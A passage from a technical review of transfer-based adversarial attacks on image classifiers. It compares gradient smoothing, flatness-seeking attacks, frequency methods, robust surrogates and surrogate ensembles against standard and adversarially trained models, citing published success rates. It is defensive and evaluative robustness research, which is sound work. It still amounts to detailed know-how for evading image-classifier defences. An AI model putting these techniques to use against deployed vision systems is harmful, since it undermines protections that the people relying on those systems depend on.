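The method led in every column, but adding the transformations cut its lead over the best rival on adversarially trained models from 24.0 to 4.6 points. With the other three surrogates, the lead was 13 to 14 points without the transformations and about 3 to 6 with them. Leads tend to shrink as success rates approach 100%, which explains part of the drop. But the method's relative advantage also shrank, since it failed about 50% less often than its best rival without the transformations and about 30% less often with them.

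The likely explanation is that gradient smoothing gave the other attacks some of the low-frequency emphasis that the method already had. The comparison added all three techniques at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of smoothing.

The transformations also raised success against standard models for every attack in the table. GRA with the transformations did better on both groups of models than cross-frequency meta-optimisation without them. An attack can therefore do well on both without explicitly balancing the two objectives. The transformations require more computation, since scaled copies multiply the number of gradients. Without them, cross-frequency meta-optimisation took 714 seconds for 1,000 images on one graphics card, about the same as GRA (753 seconds) and S²I (741 seconds).

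Weng and colleagues also made perturbations using three standard surrogates together and tested them on defended models. Their low-frequency perturbations had an average success rate of 93.4% against the four adversarially trained networks, compared with 83.2% for GRA. They also led against several defences that alter or clean the input, including JPEG compression, where they reached 96.0%. But GRA did better against a network trained to remove perturbations (69.7% to 66.3%) and slightly better against randomised smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of an image.

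### Searching for flat regions

In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for perturbations in flat regions of the surrogate's loss. They argue that some flat regions are deceptive because the loss changes sharply just beyond them. Their adversarial flatness attack (AFA) therefore penalises both differences in loss and large gradients near the adversarial example.

The table gives average success rates, in per cent, against six other standard convolutional networks and four adversarially trained models, with Inc-v3 as the surrogate. RAP, NCS and PGN are earlier attacks that also search for flat regions.

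| Attack | Standard | Adv. trained |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | 79.0 | 19.3 |
| NCS | 78.8 | 49.5 |
| PGN | 87.0 | 62.1 |
| AFA | 91.9 | 68.2 |

AFA improved on PGN by 4.9 points against standard models and 6.1 against adversarially trained ones. With Res-101 as the surrogate, the gain on adversarially trained models was only about one point. RAP and NCS, which have similar aims, were almost equally successful against standard models but 30 points apart against adversarially trained ones, so success on one group is a poor guide to success on the other.

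The explanation in terms of flatness is weaker than the results. To avoid expensive second derivatives, AFA computes four gradients around each sampled point and follows

g₀ + λ( β(g₁ − g₀) + (1 − β)(g₃ − g₂) ) + g₁ + g₂ + g₃

The terms multiplied by λ represent flatness. Zhang and colleagues added the last three gradients because the original direction could reverse during the attack. They set β to 0.5 and λ to about 0.0032, so the flatness terms change each gradient's weight by less than 0.2%. The formula is therefore almost the plain sum g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + g₃, and much of AFA's gain may come from using more gradients.

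The ablation is consistent with this. MI-FGSM with 20 random nearby points and no flatness terms already reached success rates of 75.5% against Res-101 and 62.1% against an adversarially trained Inception v3. Replacing the single gradient at each point with AFA's four raised these rates to 87.2% and 70.5%, but nearly quadrupled the running time, from 0.62 to 2.34 seconds. A new way of choosing the nearby points added about one percentage point to each rate. A fairer test would give the simpler attack 80 random points, so that both attacks use the same number of gradients.

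### Amplifying high frequencies in the input

The frequency-space attack (FSA) seems to contradict the finding that low-frequency perturbations work best against adversarially trained models. Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) designed it to amplify the high frequencies of the input, yet they report large gains against defended models in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion*. With Inc-v3 as the surrogate, FSA averaged 70.5% against the three models from ensemble adversarial training, compared with 34.0% for S²I and 45.1% for BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image.

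The contradiction is only apparent, because an attack can change the input's frequencies without including them in the finished perturbation, as with the high-frequency noise that Luo and colleagues added. If the high frequencies vary randomly between copies, gradient patterns that depend on them may even cancel when the attack averages over the copies.

FSA also smooths the gradient. It repeatedly blurs the gradient and halves its resolution, which gives five versions from fine to coarse. It then enlarges them to the original size and adds them together, giving more weight to the coarser ones. In the published setting, the coarsest version gets about 30% of the weight and the unblurred one about 12%. This smoothing acts as a low-pass filter, so FSA combines high-frequency variation in the input with a perturbation weighted towards low frequencies.

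Another result fits this interpretation. Zheng and colleagues combined FSA with six other input transformations or sets of them, and adding the translation-invariant attack gave the lowest average against eight defences, 62.8%. FSA alone averaged 68.1%, although it used 20 copies of the image instead of the eight used in the combinations. If the gradient is already smooth, more smoothing should help less or even do harm. The team did not measure the frequencies of the finished perturbations, which would be a direct check.

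It is also unclear how strongly FSA amplifies high frequencies. Before the Fourier transform, the published formula multiplies the added noise by a weight that grows with pixel position. This makes the noise stronger towards one corner of the picture but leaves its average spectrum flat. The code may instead apply the weight to frequencies, as the accompanying description suggests.

FSA's lead also depends on the surrogate. With Res-101, its advantage over BSR on the same three targets fell from more than 25 points to 4. Zheng and colleagues give tables of results only for defended models. Standard models appear only in their charts of parameter settings, so it is hard to judge what FSA gains or loses on them. Comparisons across papers can't substitute for these results, because the same attack can score differently in each paper. With the same surrogate and the same three targets, S²I reached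 49.3% in Weng and colleagues' tests, 15 points more than in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

### Keeping two frequency ranges apart

*Season* (Wang, Gao and Xu, 2026) uses one perturbation to try to fool both convolutional networks and vision transformers. It splits the gradient into two frequency ranges and gives each its own momentum and step. The method is relevant here because this split prevents the larger gradient from dominating, although Wang, Gao and Xu did not test it on adversarially trained models.

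At each iteration, *Season* blurs the gradient to get a low-frequency part and treats the remainder as the high-frequency part. It reduces high-frequency changes by 30% except in the 15% of pixels that matter least to the surrogate. It then removes any overall overlap between the two accumulated perturbations, δL and δH:

δ̂H = δH − ( ⟨δH, δL⟩ / ‖δL‖² ) · δL

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. After this step, the two perturbations are orthogonal, meaning this sum is zero.

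Orthogonal perturbations can still conflict at individual pixels. For example, if δL is (8, 8, 8, 8) and δH is (8, 8, 8, −8) over four pixels, the formula changes δH to (4, 4, 4, −12). The two are now orthogonal, but they still have opposite signs at the last pixel, where their sum changes from 0 to −4. The projection stops one perturbation from repeating or cancelling the other across the whole image, but each pixel can still change in only one direction.

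With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding *Season* to eight existing attacks raised their average success against eight standard models by 6.6 percentage points. Much of this came from two weaker attacks, which gained about 16 points each, while the strongest, DIM, gained one point. In an ablation, splitting the gradient into two parts raised MI-FGSM's success against the transformer ViT-B/16 from 29.9% to 33.9% and left its success against Res-101 almost unchanged. Adding the projection raised success to 36.1% against ViT-B/16 and 91.4% against Res-101. Treating the parts separately can thus improve success against one group of models without reducing it against the other, at least among standard models.

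The team attributes the difference between architectures to frequency, because the high-frequency part of the gradient was 1.75 times as strong as the low-frequency part for ResNet-50 but only 0.88 times as strong for ViT-B/16. Weng and colleagues' results seem consistent with this. With Inc-v3 as the source model, their low-frequency method averaged 55.7% success against five transformers, compared with 44.5% for GRA. But smoothing alone, as in the translation-invariant attack, did not help in the *Season* tests. That attack did no better than MI-FGSM against ViT-B/16, and it did worse against the transformer Swin, with 31.6% success compared with 45.7% for MI-FGSM. Feature mixing may therefore explain more of Weng and colleagues' gain on transformers than low frequencies do.

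The translation-invariant attack gained 15.5 points on average when *Season* restored the high frequencies that smoothing removes. Those gains are all on standard models. Smoothing also helps the attack against adversarially trained models, so restoring the high frequencies could reduce its success there.

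## How does the choice of surrogate models change the trade-off?

Cross-frequency meta-optimisation, GRA and AFA usually took their gradients from standard networks, but an attacker can also change the network. In the general gradient W ∗ ∇ₓL(f(T(x)), y), the surrogate f is part of the attack objective, like the loss L and the filter W, because it determines which pixel changes raise the loss. An adversarially trained surrogate ignores much of the fine detail that a standard one responds to, so its gradient depends more on the remaining features. Other adversarially trained models probably rely on those features too, but standard models may rely on them less.

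### Slightly robust surrogates

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, varied the surrogate's robustness while keeping its architecture fixed. They used ten ResNet-50 models, trained against perturbations with Euclidean-norm budgets of 0 (standard training), 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. These budgets are small. On pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a norm of 0.1 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image changes each value by about 0.07 on the 0–255 scale, and a norm of 3 changes each by about 2. The attack had the usual budget of 16.

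The targeted attacks ran for 300 iterations on 1,000 images. They combined momentum, random resizing and light gradient smoothing with a loss that directly raises the chosen label's logit. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the ten surrogates. The first column of results averages the figures for eight standard convolutional networks. ViT and CLIP are transformers, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions instead of assigning ImageNet labels.

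| Surrogate's training budget | Convolutional targets | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 43.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 57.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Success against the convolutional targets peaked at a training budget of about 0.1, and success against the transformers peaked at a larger budget.

Examples from the standard surrogate did not transfer to adversarially trained targets, which had trained with a budget of 3, even though the attack's perturbations were much larger than those the targets were trained to resist. Success against these targets rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. Increasing the surrogate's training budget up to about 0.1 therefore helps against both standard and adversarially trained targets. Increasing it further still improves success on adversarially trained models but reduces it on standard convolutional ones.

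The best surrogate also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, average success against the eight convolutional targets was 12.8% for the standard surrogate, 53.5% for the robust surrogate with a budget of 0.1 and 61.2% for the one with a budget of 1. The two robust surrogates rank the other way round in the table, so a budget of 0.1 is not best for every loss.

To explain the peak, Springer and colleagues tested how much models share features. They altered an image until its features in the surrogate's second-to-last layer resembled those of an unrelated image. Then they measured the cosine similarity between the two images' features in another network, over 9,900 pairs. With VGG-16 as the other network, the similarity was 0.33 for the standard surrogate, 0.53 for the surrogate trained at a budget of 0.1, and 0.33 again for the one trained at a budget of 5. With ViT, it rose from 0.07 to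 0.21 and fell back to 0.09.

The team concludes that a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every standard network they tested, while two standard networks may share few features. They suspect that a very robust network ignores many of the features that standard models use. The similarity test supports this, but it isn't fully independent of the transfer results, because it uses perturbations from the same surrogates and nearly the same optimiser. Anything that makes a surrogate's gradients transfer better, such as a smoother loss, could raise both measures.

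### Comparing surrogates on both kinds of target

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 convolutional and transformer architectures and compared them with standard versions. Their main comparison uses four of the small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The attack, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness, and then applies momentum. They used a perturbation budget of ε = 16 and tested on 2,000 ImageNet images, two per class.

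The results are target accuracies, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The clean accuracies are averages of the figures for individual targets.

| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Replacing a standard surrogate with an adversarially trained one made the attack stronger against both kinds of target, lowering accuracy by 35 points on adversarially trained targets and by 6 points on standard ones.

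Awad and colleagues emphasise that adversarially trained models are especially vulnerable to each other. Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained targets to 13.2% and that of standard targets to 26.6%. Part of this gap existed before the attack because adversarially trained targets had lower clean accuracy, and both groups lost about 51 to 52 points. The claim holds in relative terms, since adversarially trained targets lost 80% of their clean accuracy and standard targets lost 66%.

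Separate averages for each surrogate show that architecture matters too. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

| Surrogate architecture | Standard targets: standard surrogate | Standard targets: adv. trained surrogate | Adv. trained targets: standard surrogate | Adv. trained targets: adv. trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 28.5 | 23.6 | 49.0 | 11.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 45.1 | 8.4 |
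| MobileNet | 40.0 | 28.2 | 49.1 | 11.3 |
| ViT-Tiny | 40.2 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 21.7 |

The adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 was the strongest of the eight surrogates against both standard and adversarially trained targets, so an attacker choosing among them would face no trade-off. Against standard targets, a good architecture helped more than adversarial training, since the standard EfficientNet-B0 beat the adversarially trained versions of the other three architectures.

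A standard surrogate can also be better when the target belongs to the same family. Adversarial examples made with a standard DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of a standard DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for examples made with an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. When EfficientNet-B0 was the surrogate and a standard EfficientNet-B7 the target, accuracy fell to 14.4% with the standard surrogate and 22.9% with the adversarially trained one. Closely related standard networks seem to share even their fragile features, which examples made with an adversarially trained surrogate no longer exploit.

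Awad and colleagues explain the general advantage with heat maps. For a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that perturbations aimed at whole parts of an object transfer better because many models use those parts. Like earlier explanations of this kind, this one is based on examples rather than a measurement across many images. They also conclude that tests of a robust model should cover how well attacks made on it transfer, since anyone who publishes such a model also gives attackers a good surrogate.

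### An older result with the opposite sign

In their paper on adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues also tested transfer between CIFAR-10 networks. They used seven-step PGD with a budget of 8, and surrogate and target had the same architecture but different random starting weights. These are the target accuracies for their wide networks:

| Surrogate | Standard target | Adversarially trained target |
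|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Standard | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 79.7% | 64.2% |

Against the adversarially trained target, an adversarially trained surrogate was again the better choice. Against the standard target, the result was the opposite of what Awad and colleagues found. Examples made with the standard surrogate fooled the target on every image, while those made with the adversarially trained surrogate left most of the target's accuracy intact. The smaller networks showed the same pattern.

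The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Identical architectures favour the standard surrogate, as they did within the DenseNet and EfficientNet families. The ratio of the attack budget to the surrogate's training budget may matter even more. Mądry and colleagues trained and attacked with the same budget of 8, and their adversarially trained network still classified half of the images correctly under a white-box attack with the same settings, so many of the perturbations they transferred had not fooled their own surrogate. Awad and colleagues trained with a budget of 2 and attacked with 16. Their adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 was already down to 8% accuracy at a white-box budget of 5, so at 16 the attack could push images far beyond the point where the surrogate fails.

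This also fits the peak that Springer and colleagues found. A slightly robust surrogate directs the attack towards shared features and is still easy to fool, while one that is robust to perturbations as large as the attack's may hardly respond to it. Comparing results across papers cannot separate this effect from the effects of dataset, architecture and attack method.

How well a surrogate works also depends on the rest of the attack objective. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, the adversarially trained Inc-v3adv was a poor surrogate for a standard model until they added a low-frequency mask, so adversarial training alone had not removed the unhelpful high frequencies from the perturbation. Inc-v3adv was trained on single-step adversarial examples, which may leave its gradients noisier than those of a PGD-trained model.

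### Success rate and distortion

A high success rate can reflect the size of the perturbation more than the choice of surrogate. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) gives the example of a robust surrogate and a weak target. Fooling the surrogate takes a large perturbation, which will fool the weak target even if its direction suits that target badly. In the opposite case, a weak surrogate needs only a small perturbation, which will rarely fool a robust target.

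They therefore measure how far the attacker must go along the surrogate's direction before the target gives a wrong answer. Distortion here is the Euclidean norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which is roughly the average change per value. The score compares the distortion d of the transferred attack with that of two attacks made on the target itself, one white-box and one that uses only queries:

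score = Σ(d − d_query) / Σ(d_white − d_query)

The sums run over the test images. The score is 1 if the transferred attack needs no more distortion than the white-box attack and 0 if it needs as much as the query attack. For example, if the white-box attack needs a distortion of 1 on an image and the query attack needs 9, a transferred attack that needs 3 scores 0.75 and one that needs 11 scores −0.25. Both transferred attacks would succeed under a distortion budget of 16.

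Maho and colleagues applied this to 48 ImageNet models and 100 images. The DIM attack scored −0.16 on average with a randomly chosen surrogate, slightly worse than the query attack, and 0.52 with the best surrogate for each image. The choice of surrogate therefore matters a great deal, but these results don't test the argument about robust surrogates, because only one of the 48 models was very robust. That model was a very difficult target, and the paper does not measure how much of its success as a surrogate comes from extra distortion.

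The argument is strongest for attacks that enlarge a perturbation until the surrogate fails, and weaker when every attack has the same ε. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the robust surrogate and the weak target fit the imagined case exactly, yet the target kept 79.7% accuracy with a fixed budget of 8. The effect could still occur at a fixed ε, because ε limits only the largest change. Attacks whose gradients often reverse leave part of the budget unused. If adversarially trained surrogates have steadier gradients, part of their advantage could come from using more of the budget. Comparing the surrogates again at equal Euclidean distortion would show how much.

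### Averaging several surrogates

Instead of looking for one surrogate that suits both kinds of target, an attacker can combine a standard and an adversarially trained one. The simplest ensembles average the models' outputs or their losses. Averaging losses gives the gradient

Σₖ wₖ ∇ₓL( fₖ(x), y )

and averaging logits gives

∇ₓL( Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x), y )

where wₖ is the weight of surrogate k and the weights add up to 1. The two look alike but treat resistant models differently.

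With cross-entropy and only two labels, a model's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. Suppose the attack has already fooled a standard surrogate, for which p = 0.01, but an adversarially trained one still has p = 0.90. If the attacker averages the losses, the two gradients are scaled by 0.99 and 0.10, so the standard surrogate has about ten times the influence even though it is already fooled. If the attacker averages the logits, both models share one probability, about 0.23, and both gradients are scaled by 0.77.

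Averaging logits removes this imbalance but can leave others. Adversarial training usually makes a model's output change more slowly with the input, so its gradient is smaller than a standard model's. If a standard surrogate has a gradient of +3 at a pixel and an adversarially trained one has −1, averaging them with equal weights gives +1, and the sign step moves the pixel a full step in the standard model's direction. Scaling each model's gradient to the same overall size would give the adversarially trained surrogate more influence, but it would not resolve the conflict at pixels where the two gradients have opposite signs, just as it would not when two objectives conflict on one surrogate.

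### Adaptive weights and a filter for conflicts

AdaEA addresses both the weights and the opposing gradients. Chen, Yin and colleagues designed it for ensembles that combine convolutional networks and transformers, whose gradients also point in very different directions (*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, 2023).

At every iteration, AdaEA takes a trial step with each surrogate's gradient and measures the effect on the other surrogates. Let s_{k,i} be the loss of model k after a step along the gradient of model i. The score of model i is

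ρᵢ = β/(K − 1) · Σ_{k≠i} s_{k,i} / s_{k,k}

where K is the number of surrogates. The ratio compares the step from model i with the step that model k would have chosen for itself. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

The parameter β controls how strongly the weights favour the best surrogate, and Chen and colleagues set it to 10. Suppose that, in an ensemble of two, the first model's step raises the second model's loss to 60% of what the second model's own step achieves, and the second model's step raises the first model's loss to 90% of what the first model's own step achieves. Multiplying these ratios by β gives scores of 6 and 9, and the weights are about 5% and 95%. With β = 1, the weights would be 43% and 57%. With the published setting, the attack can therefore come close to using a single surrogate at each step.

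AdaEA uses a filter to exclude pixels where the surrogates' gradients conflict, so each step changes only the other pixels. At each pixel, a model's gradient has three entries, one for each colour channel. The method computes the cosine similarity between these vectors for every pair of surrogates and averages the results. If the average is −0.3 or lower, it sets the combined gradient at that pixel to zero. For example, the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0) have a similarity of −0.95, so an ensemble of two surrogates with these gradients would leave the pixel unchanged in that step.

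Chen and colleagues tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10, with two convolutional networks and two transformers as surrogates. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Method | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 30.0 | 23.9 |
| Adaptive weights | 39.5 | 40.2 |
| Filter | 38.3 | 47.6 |
| Both | 40.9 | 49.7 |

Each part helped against both groups, and the filter alone nearly doubled success against transformers. But larger values of β raised success against transformers while reducing it against convolutional networks, and a stricter filter had a similar, milder effect. The gains were much smaller on ImageNet, where AdaEA raised average success from 46.4% to 49.4%.

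AdaEA barely helped against adversarially trained targets. All four surrogates were standard models, and weighting them better cannot supply a direction that none of them provides. With I-FGSM as the base attack, the average against three networks from ensemble adversarial training rose from 0.59% to 0.85%, and with random resizing it rose from 1.66% to 2.42%. The paper's caption calls these figures robust accuracy but marks the highest values as the best, so they are presumably success rates.

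Adding an adversarially trained surrogate could supply that direction, but AdaEA might then suppress it. In an ensemble of three standard models and one adversarially trained model, the adversarially trained model's score would depend entirely on how well its steps work against the other three. Its weight might be high if it behaved like the surrogates of Awad and colleagues, but could fall close to zero if it behaved like the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The attack would then make almost no use of the only surrogate that resembled the targets it was failing to fool. AdaEA's filter could cause a similar problem by leaving much of the image unchanged if the two kinds of model disagree at many pixels.

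Other methods are designed to make the surrogates' gradients agree. Zhang and colleagues' tricks for ensembles include gradient alignment, shuffling the models and transforming their inputs asynchronously. An earlier method, SVRE, reduces the variance between the surrogates' gradients. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, SVRE improved on plain averaging by two to three points with I-FGSM as the base attack, but with random resizing it lowered average success from 72.4% to 33.5%. Reducing disagreement between surrogates therefore doesn't reliably help, and a method that improves one base attack may weaken another.

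### Ensembles that contain both kinds of model

Competitors in the 2017 contest had reason to mix surrogates because their images had to work against unknown defences. The winning team, which included Dong and colleagues, attacked standard and adversarially trained networks together, but its images still rarely fooled the most resistant defence.

Another team in the contest found that fooling an adversarially trained surrogate took considerably more iterations than fooling a standard one. If the number of steps is fixed, an attack on an ensemble may therefore fool the standard models by a large margin while the adversarially trained ones still classify the image correctly. The team's dynamic iterative ensemble method selects which surrogates to include at each step, so it can drop a model once the attack has made enough progress on it and concentrate on those that are harder to fool.

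AdaEA favours surrogates whose gradients also harm the others, while the dynamic ensemble favours those the attack has not yet fooled. For a mix of standard and adversarially trained surrogates, the second criterion seems safer because it cannot permanently leave out a resistant model. However, later steps against the resistant models may undo earlier progress on the standard ones. An attack that keeps checking the excluded models could bring them back when this happens, though the checks require extra forward passes.

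Most later ensemble experiments did not mix standard and adversarially trained surrogates. Weng and colleagues combined only standard surrogates and used adversarially trained models as targets, as did Dong and colleagues in their translation-invariant attack. Sharma and colleagues used both kinds of surrogate but never in the same group. Springer and colleagues expected slightly robust surrogates to work well in ensembles but did not test this, and Awad and colleagues compared their surrogates one at a time.

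Maho and colleagues included one very robust model in their pool of 48 candidates, but their ensemble results do not isolate its contribution. The results do show that the choice of surrogates can matter more than their number. Against one transformer, three selected models scored 0.56, while 20 randomly chosen models scored 0.47. The selection rule, called FiT, multiplies the similarity between the surrogate's and the target's answers on 200 ordinary images by a measure that is high when the surrogate's perturbation fools the other available models with little distortion. Computing the similarity requires queries to the target, which a pure transfer attacker cannot make. The distortion measure requires none and did nearly as well alone, averaging 0.62 for three selected surrogates compared with 0.64 for the full rule.

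That second quantity could also guide a mixed ensemble, provided the pool contains enough adversarially trained models. In a pool with one very robust model and 47 others, the average mostly reflects how well a perturbation suits the 47. An attacker who wants to fool both kinds could instead average the distortion within each group and give the two groups equal weight. The models that Awad and colleagues have released would allow a direct test. It could compare two standard and two adversarially trained surrogates with four of either kind, using the same architectures, number of gradients and Euclidean distortion.

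## Do the findings hold for stronger adversarially trained models?

The findings hold in part. Gradient smoothing and adversarially trained surrogates still make attacks succeed more often on adversarially trained targets and less often on standard ones, even when the adversarially trained targets are much stronger than the four usual networks. But attacks made on standard surrogates rarely fool the stronger models, and some improvements that matter against the four older networks make little difference against the stronger ones.

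### How weak the older targets are

An attacker with access to the older networks' gradients can defeat them with much smaller perturbations than usual. When Kurakin and colleagues ran an iterative attack on their adversarially trained Inception v3, its accuracy fell to 29.1% at ε = 2 and 7.5% at ε = 4. A standard Inception v3 scored 23.3% and 5.5%, so single-step adversarial training raised accuracy by only two points at ε = 4. Tramèr and colleagues found similar error rates under this kind of attack for their ensemble adversarially trained networks.

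Transferred examples now fool these networks most of the time too, even though the networks were built to resist them. In 2017, Dong and colleagues crafted adversarial images on six networks together and tested them on a seventh. The images fooled the adversarially trained networks about 60% of the time, although the surrogates included other adversarially trained models. Later attacks did not need adversarially trained surrogates. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022), momentum attacks crafted on four standard networks fooled Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens between 84% and 92% of the time.

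Multi-step adversarial training gives better protection even when the intended perturbation budget is the same. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues compared two networks meant to withstand ε = 16, one from ensemble adversarial training and the other trained with PGD and given denoising layers. The PGD-trained network did best of the eight ImageNet models under white-box attack, though its clean accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 73.5% for the ensemble-trained network.

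### RobustBench and AutoAttack

RobustBench ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that need no manual tuning. An image counts towards a model's robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the set. On ImageNet, RobustBench uses a perturbation budget of 4, while transfer studies commonly use 16.

The older Inception networks were trained on perturbations of up to 16, so the usual transfer test stays within their training range. The same test goes far beyond the budget of models designed for RobustBench. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) gives that budget as 8 in one passage, but even that is only half of 16.

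*RobustBlack* tests whether black-box attacks that work on standard models also work on RobustBench models. Its first experiment ran nine transfer attacks and four attacks that query the target on a standard ResNet-50 and on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with multi-step examples. The transfer attacks used ten iterations and a standard WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate. The test set was 5,000 ImageNet images. The table gives some of the success rates in per cent.

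| Attack | Standard, ε = 4 | Adv. trained, ε = 4 | Standard, ε = 16 | Adv. trained, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8 | 1.5 | 88.8 | 10.5 |
| DIM | 71.3 | 1.9 | 94.6 | 12.1 |
| DIM + TI | 43.6 | 2.3 | 83.5 | 15.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.8 | 1.7 | 94.8 | 12.7 |
| LGV | 90.1 | 1.3 | 99.7 | 15.2 |
| BASES | 81.1 | 2.8 | 99.6 | 13.8 |
| TREMBA | 89.6 | 3.6 | 99.8 | 32.7 |

LGV computes gradients on many versions of the surrogate, collected during extra training at a high learning rate. BASES and TREMBA also query the target model. BASES uses the target's outputs to reweight ten surrogates, and TREMBA uses them to guide a generator trained to produce perturbations.

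The paper's first finding is that even advanced attacks have low success rates against a model with plain adversarial training. At ε = 4, the best result was 16%, from Square, which uses no surrogate and changes random square patches according to the target's responses. With four times the computation, BASES and TREMBA still reached only 2.6% and 5.2%. A budget of 16 raised success considerably, but no transfer attack exceeded 16%.

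These rates are also low because *RobustBlack* counts an attack as successful only if it changes the model's answer, whereas many transfer studies count every misclassified image. The difference is large for models with poor clean accuracy. The weakest model in the paper, a ResNet-18, has a robust accuracy of 25.3%, and AutoAttack's success rate against it is 50.5%. These figures imply that the model classifies only about half of the clean images correctly, so if every error counted, even an attack that changed no answers would have a success rate near 50%. This may partly explain why the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues reports a 40.6% success rate for MI-FGSM against its adversarially trained target at ε = 16.

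### Does white-box robustness carry over?

The second experiment tested nine RobustBench models (the abstract mentions eight defences) and added a fourteenth attack. The table gives each model's robust accuracy at ε = 4 and the success rates of two transfer attacks at ε = 16, all in per cent. The ResNet-50 figures differ slightly from those in the first experiment.

| Target | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | DIM | DIM + TI |
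|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25.3 | 13.5 | 18.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.0 | 13.1 | 18.0 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.1 | 12.1 | 17.3 |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 48.1 | 7.8 | 10.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.8 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| Swin-B | 56.2 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | 58.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Swin-L | 59.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack carries over to black-box attacks. The table supports this across training methods. The first three models had plain adversarial training, while the ConvNeXt and Swin models also had extensive pre-training and data augmentation. Transfer attacks fool the ConvNeXt and Swin models less than half as often as the first three. Even the plainly trained models resist transfer attacks well compared with the older networks. In an earlier test, adversarial examples made on Inc-v3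 using DIM with TI fooled IncRes-v2ens 30.4% of the time, although that network had been trained for the larger budget.

Robust accuracy is a less reliable guide to small differences between models. At ε = 4, AutoAttack's success rate was 50.5% on the ResNet-18 and 42.9% on the WideResNet, but MI-FGSM's was nearly the same on both, at 1.28% and 1.34%. The combined model, which mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained network and a standard one, is a clearer exception. It ranks second for robustness under AutoAttack, but BASES fooled it 4.8% of the time at ε = 4, compared with 1.0% to 1.4% for the separate ConvNeXt and Swin models. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its standard network is vulnerable to perturbations from standard surrogates.

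### Smoothing still favours one group

The same results can be used to check whether gradient smoothing makes attacks more successful on standard models but less successful on adversarially trained ones, or the reverse, which the paper does not discuss. According to the listed settings, its TI attack includes DIM's random resizing and differs from DIM only in the 15 × 15 smoothing kernel, so comparing the two isolates the effect of smoothing.

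With a standard surrogate at ε = 16, smoothing lowered success against the standard ResNet-50 by 11 points and raised it by 2 to 5 points against eight of the nine RobustBench models. Success fell slightly against the ninth, the combined model, as expected if its standard half is the weak point. At ε = 4, success against each target moved in the same direction as at ε = 16, but it fell by 28 points on the standard model and rose by at most one point on any other. The trade-off therefore also holds for stronger models, but the attacker loses much more success on the standard model than they gain on the stronger ones.

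The effect of smoothing reversed when the surrogate was adversarially trained. In the paper's third experiment, at ε = 4, smoothing lowered attack success against all four adversarially trained targets, for example from 9.7% to 7.3% on ConvNeXt-L. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency mask had helped most on the older adversarially trained surrogates. If multi-step training already removes the unhelpful high frequencies from a surrogate's gradient, a filter can only remove useful directions.

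### More iterations

The number of iterations matters less. Djilani and colleagues ran the transfer attacks for 10, 20 and 50 iterations at ε = 16 and describe the effect as negligible. With more iterations, MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 88.8% to 93.8% against the standard ResNet-50 and from 10.5% to 12.7% against the adversarially trained one, so improving the attack on one did not weaken it on the other.

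More iterations slightly lowered attack success rates on the strongest targets. Between 10 and 50 iterations, VMI-FGSM's success rate rose from 94.8% to 99.1% on the standard ResNet-50, but fell from 6.5% to 5.5% on ConvNeXt-L and from 5.1% to 4.6% on Swin-L. Admix showed the same pattern. Longer runs may make the perturbation more specific to standard models, but the changes are too small to be strong evidence of this. These runs also used a single objective, so they do not repeat Weng and colleagues' switching experiment.

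### Surrogates of matching robustness

The third finding of *RobustBlack* is that attacks transfer better when the surrogate and target models are similarly robust. Djilani and colleagues replaced the standard surrogate, a WideResNet-101-2, with an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. For BASES, they replaced the ten standard surrogates with this network and an adversarially trained Swin-B. The table gives success rates in per cent at ε = 4.

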